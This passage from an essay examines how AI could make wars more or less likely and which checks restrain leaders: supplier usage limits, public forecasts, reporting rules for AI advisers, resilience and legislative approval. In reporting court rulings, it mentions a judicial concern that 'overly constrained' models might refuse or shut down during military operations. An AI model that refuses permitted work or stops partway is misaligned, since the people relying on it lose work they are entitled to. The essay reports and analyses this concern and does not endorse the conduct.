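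Suppliers can also limit what customers do with their models. The clearest test began in 2025, when OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop military versions of their AI for the Pentagon (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Anthropic's terms barred customers from putting Claude in charge of lethal weapons or using it for mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused this term on 26 February. Days later Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

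The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

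The military turned to other AI suppliers without waiting for the courts. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later, the Pentagon's technology chief said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and that the Maven targeting system had switched months before (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

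The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates." Through a lawsuit, Biddle obtained a contract document containing that phrase. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted that within hours.

Anthropic kept its limits on the use of Claude and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the military kept the capability. The limits covered only autonomous weapons and surveillance, so they would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to plan a war. A limit restrains a government only if every good supplier imposes it. If each of four suppliers independently had a 70% chance of keeping the limit, the chance that all four would keep it is only 24%.

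Limits are more useful against customers who have no power over the supplier. Anthropic could block the Iran-linked user who was tracking American ships. That user could still download a publicly available model and run it unsupervised, but would lose whatever advantage Claude had over it.

### Publishing the cost of a war

A leader can ignore or hide a forecast of heavy losses in a war if no one else sees it. If legislators and voters see it too, they can refuse to fund the war or remove the leader who starts it. Forethought expects that when many people have similar analyses, it becomes harder to manipulate the public or exploit secret information.

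People would have to trust the forecaster. Forethought suggests a government agency, non-partisan in practice, that uses AI to inform decisions or checks how other agencies use it. Groups with different politics could also train their own models and see whether their predictions agree. If models built by a war's supporters and opponents both predicted 20,000 deaths, either side would find the figure hard to dismiss as propaganda.

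The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that publishing a forecast may not be enough. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's chief economic adviser, said publicly that a war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. The White House budget director called that figure far too high. Congress authorised the war the next month, and Lindsey lost his job in December. By 2011 the United States had spent roughly $800 billion, so Lindsey's estimate was too low, but it was closer than those of the colleagues who contradicted him. A forecaster with a long public record might have been more persuasive, though even the best AI systems have almost no record of forecasting the cost of wars.

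Publishing a forecast can also help an enemy. If it predicts that a country's voters would stop supporting a war after 5,000 deaths, a rival learns how many deaths it would have to inflict. An agency could reduce this danger by publishing the likely deaths, costs and length of a war while withholding the country's weaknesses and the number of deaths its voters would tolerate. But a rival with its own AI may be able to estimate that number anyway.

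Forecasts could also change the events they predict, for example by causing a panic. Forethought thinks this will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal. That leaves time to work out how to handle it, but until people trust AI forecasts, the forecasts will do little to restrain leaders.

If independent groups can make forecasts, they can publish them without a leader's cooperation. A dictator can ban such groups at home, but foreigners can still publish forecasts of the losses his war would cause, and his generals, allies and trading partners can read them. These readers may have some power to stop him even if voters have none.

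### What an AI adviser should have to report

An AI adviser that reports only the chance of success can hide the most important difference between two plans. Suppose two plans for a landing each have a 70% chance of success. If the first fails, 2,000 people die, so its expected death toll from failure is 600. The second is the same except that it also has a 1% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills 10 million, which raises its expected death toll to more than 100,000. An adviser should therefore have to report the worst outcomes separately, along with how uncertain their probabilities are.

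It should also be required to describe the rival's likely response. Elbaum and Panter found that adding about 50 words of general advice on escalation lowered their small model's escalation score by only 8%, while telling the model to plan how to avoid unwanted responses from adversaries lowered the score by 28%.

Losses to outsiders are harder to report fairly. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of invented incidents that differed only in which country was the aggressor and which was the victim. Another model scored how unequally each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. They differed most in word choice and in whom they held responsible. The study did not ask models to count deaths,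 but a government could apply the same method to a war plan by swapping the countries' names and checking whether the model still describes the civilian losses the same way.

A leader should also see where models disagree. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers on nuclear escalation, but no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. Consulting several models would therefore reveal disagreement about escalation, but agreement could mean only that the models learned the same assumptions. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the order of the options and checking whether the list leaves out an answer the model would otherwise give. An adviser could report all the results to prevent an official from picking the one run that supports an attack.

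Planners also need to see how strong the evidence for a forecast is. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes that companies grade each assumption in a strategy as documented, tested, inferred, asserted or contradicted. In the island example, satellite images might document that the neighbour's batteries are under repair, while the belief that its ally will stay out might only be asserted. The paper also proposes that critics report directly to the board, separately from the managers' reply.

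People could also use AI to argue against a plan. Human devil's advocates often struggle to defend views they do not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' decisions about risk under the right conditions.

Differences in rank complicate this. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior." When an AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. When juniors could also privately send objections for the AI to post as its own, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study measured how people felt about discussions such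 as whom to promote, not whether they decided well, so it is weak evidence about how a war cabinet would respond.

None of these rules stops a leader who wants an attack from switching to a less critical adviser. Such a leader can also use the criticism to improve the plan, as Japanese naval officers did after losing the first run of their Pearl Harbor game. The rules would restrain that leader only if someone else saw the same report and could act on it. A bipartisan Senate bill moves slightly in that direction by having the defence secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But the secretary would be writing rules for a department that has been asking its suppliers for fewer restrictions.

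### Making attack unprofitable

The leader in the earlier threshold example gains 1 from a successful attack, loses 4 in a catastrophe, and attacks when the chance of success is above 80%. If AI finds a plan with a 95% chance, the leader attacks. But if the victim's surviving forces would do 1.5 of damage even after a successful attack, the leader's best possible result is −0.5. No plan is then worth carrying out, however good the AI is, and an accurate forecast would show the leader this.

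Missile submarines have this effect, but few countries have them. Other countries can reduce what an attacker gains. If spare power equipment and well-stocked shelters meant that bombing no longer forced a surrender, the gain from success might fall from 1 to 0.25, and the leader would attack only if the chance of success were above 94%. Finland has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Resilience also helps against groups that do not fear retaliation. For example, vaccine stockpiles limit the harm from an engineered disease regardless of its makers' motives.

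Forces that can survive a first strike may also embolden an aggressor that has them. Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep NATO out of the war in Ukraine, and Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Shelters and spare transformers pose much less of this danger because they can't be used to attack. They may still fail to deter a leader who expects to lose office unless there is a war.

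That leader is easier to stop at home. In August 2013 the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against the government's plan to join air strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and the prime minister dropped the plan. President Obama then asked Congress for approval and put off American strikes while Russia helped arrange for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons. Syria used nerve gas again in 2017, so a check on a leader can work without always leading to a good result.

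Suppose a leader and a legislature each have a 30% chance of mistaking a disastrous war for a sensible one. If both must approve and their errors are independent, the chance of starting that war falls to 9%. If both rely completely on the same AI forecast, the chance stays at 30%. A legislature therefore needs its own advisers and models as well as a vote.

Critics of such checks worry that they would delay the response to an attack. A rule could let a leader respond to an attack immediately but still require approval to start a war. This rule is harder to apply when a leader says that the enemy will strike within hours. Requiring the leader to show the evidence to a few senior legislators could expose a weak claim without much delay, but the legislators might be afraid to refuse approval.

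*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a recent American proposal to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Human control can stop a machine from attacking by mistake, but it does not restrain the human in charge. An American president, for example, can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

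### Which measures depend least on goodwill

This ranking runs from the measures that depend least on goodwill to those that depend most on it.

| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect on someone who wants to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces and resilience | The defender's own government and taxpayers | Strong, unless the attacker gains from war itself |
| Checks on leaders | Legislators and officials willing to refuse | Strong where leaders obey the law |
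| Public forecasts of a war's cost | Independent forecasters, and people able to stop the leader | Moderate in democracies, weak elsewhere |
| Limits on access | Every good supplier, and governments that respect their terms | Useful against small groups, weak against great powers |
| Building protective tools first | Developers, and usually the governments that use the tools | Weak, except for tools that warn the victim |
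| Reporting rules for AI advisers | The leader, unless the law sends the report to others | Very weak |

The order would be almost reversed if we ranked by speed and cost. The United States takes about a decade to build a new class of missile submarine, while an official can change an AI adviser's instructions today to include a question about how the rival would respond. That question might be enough for a leader who is only misinformed and wants to avoid a disaster.
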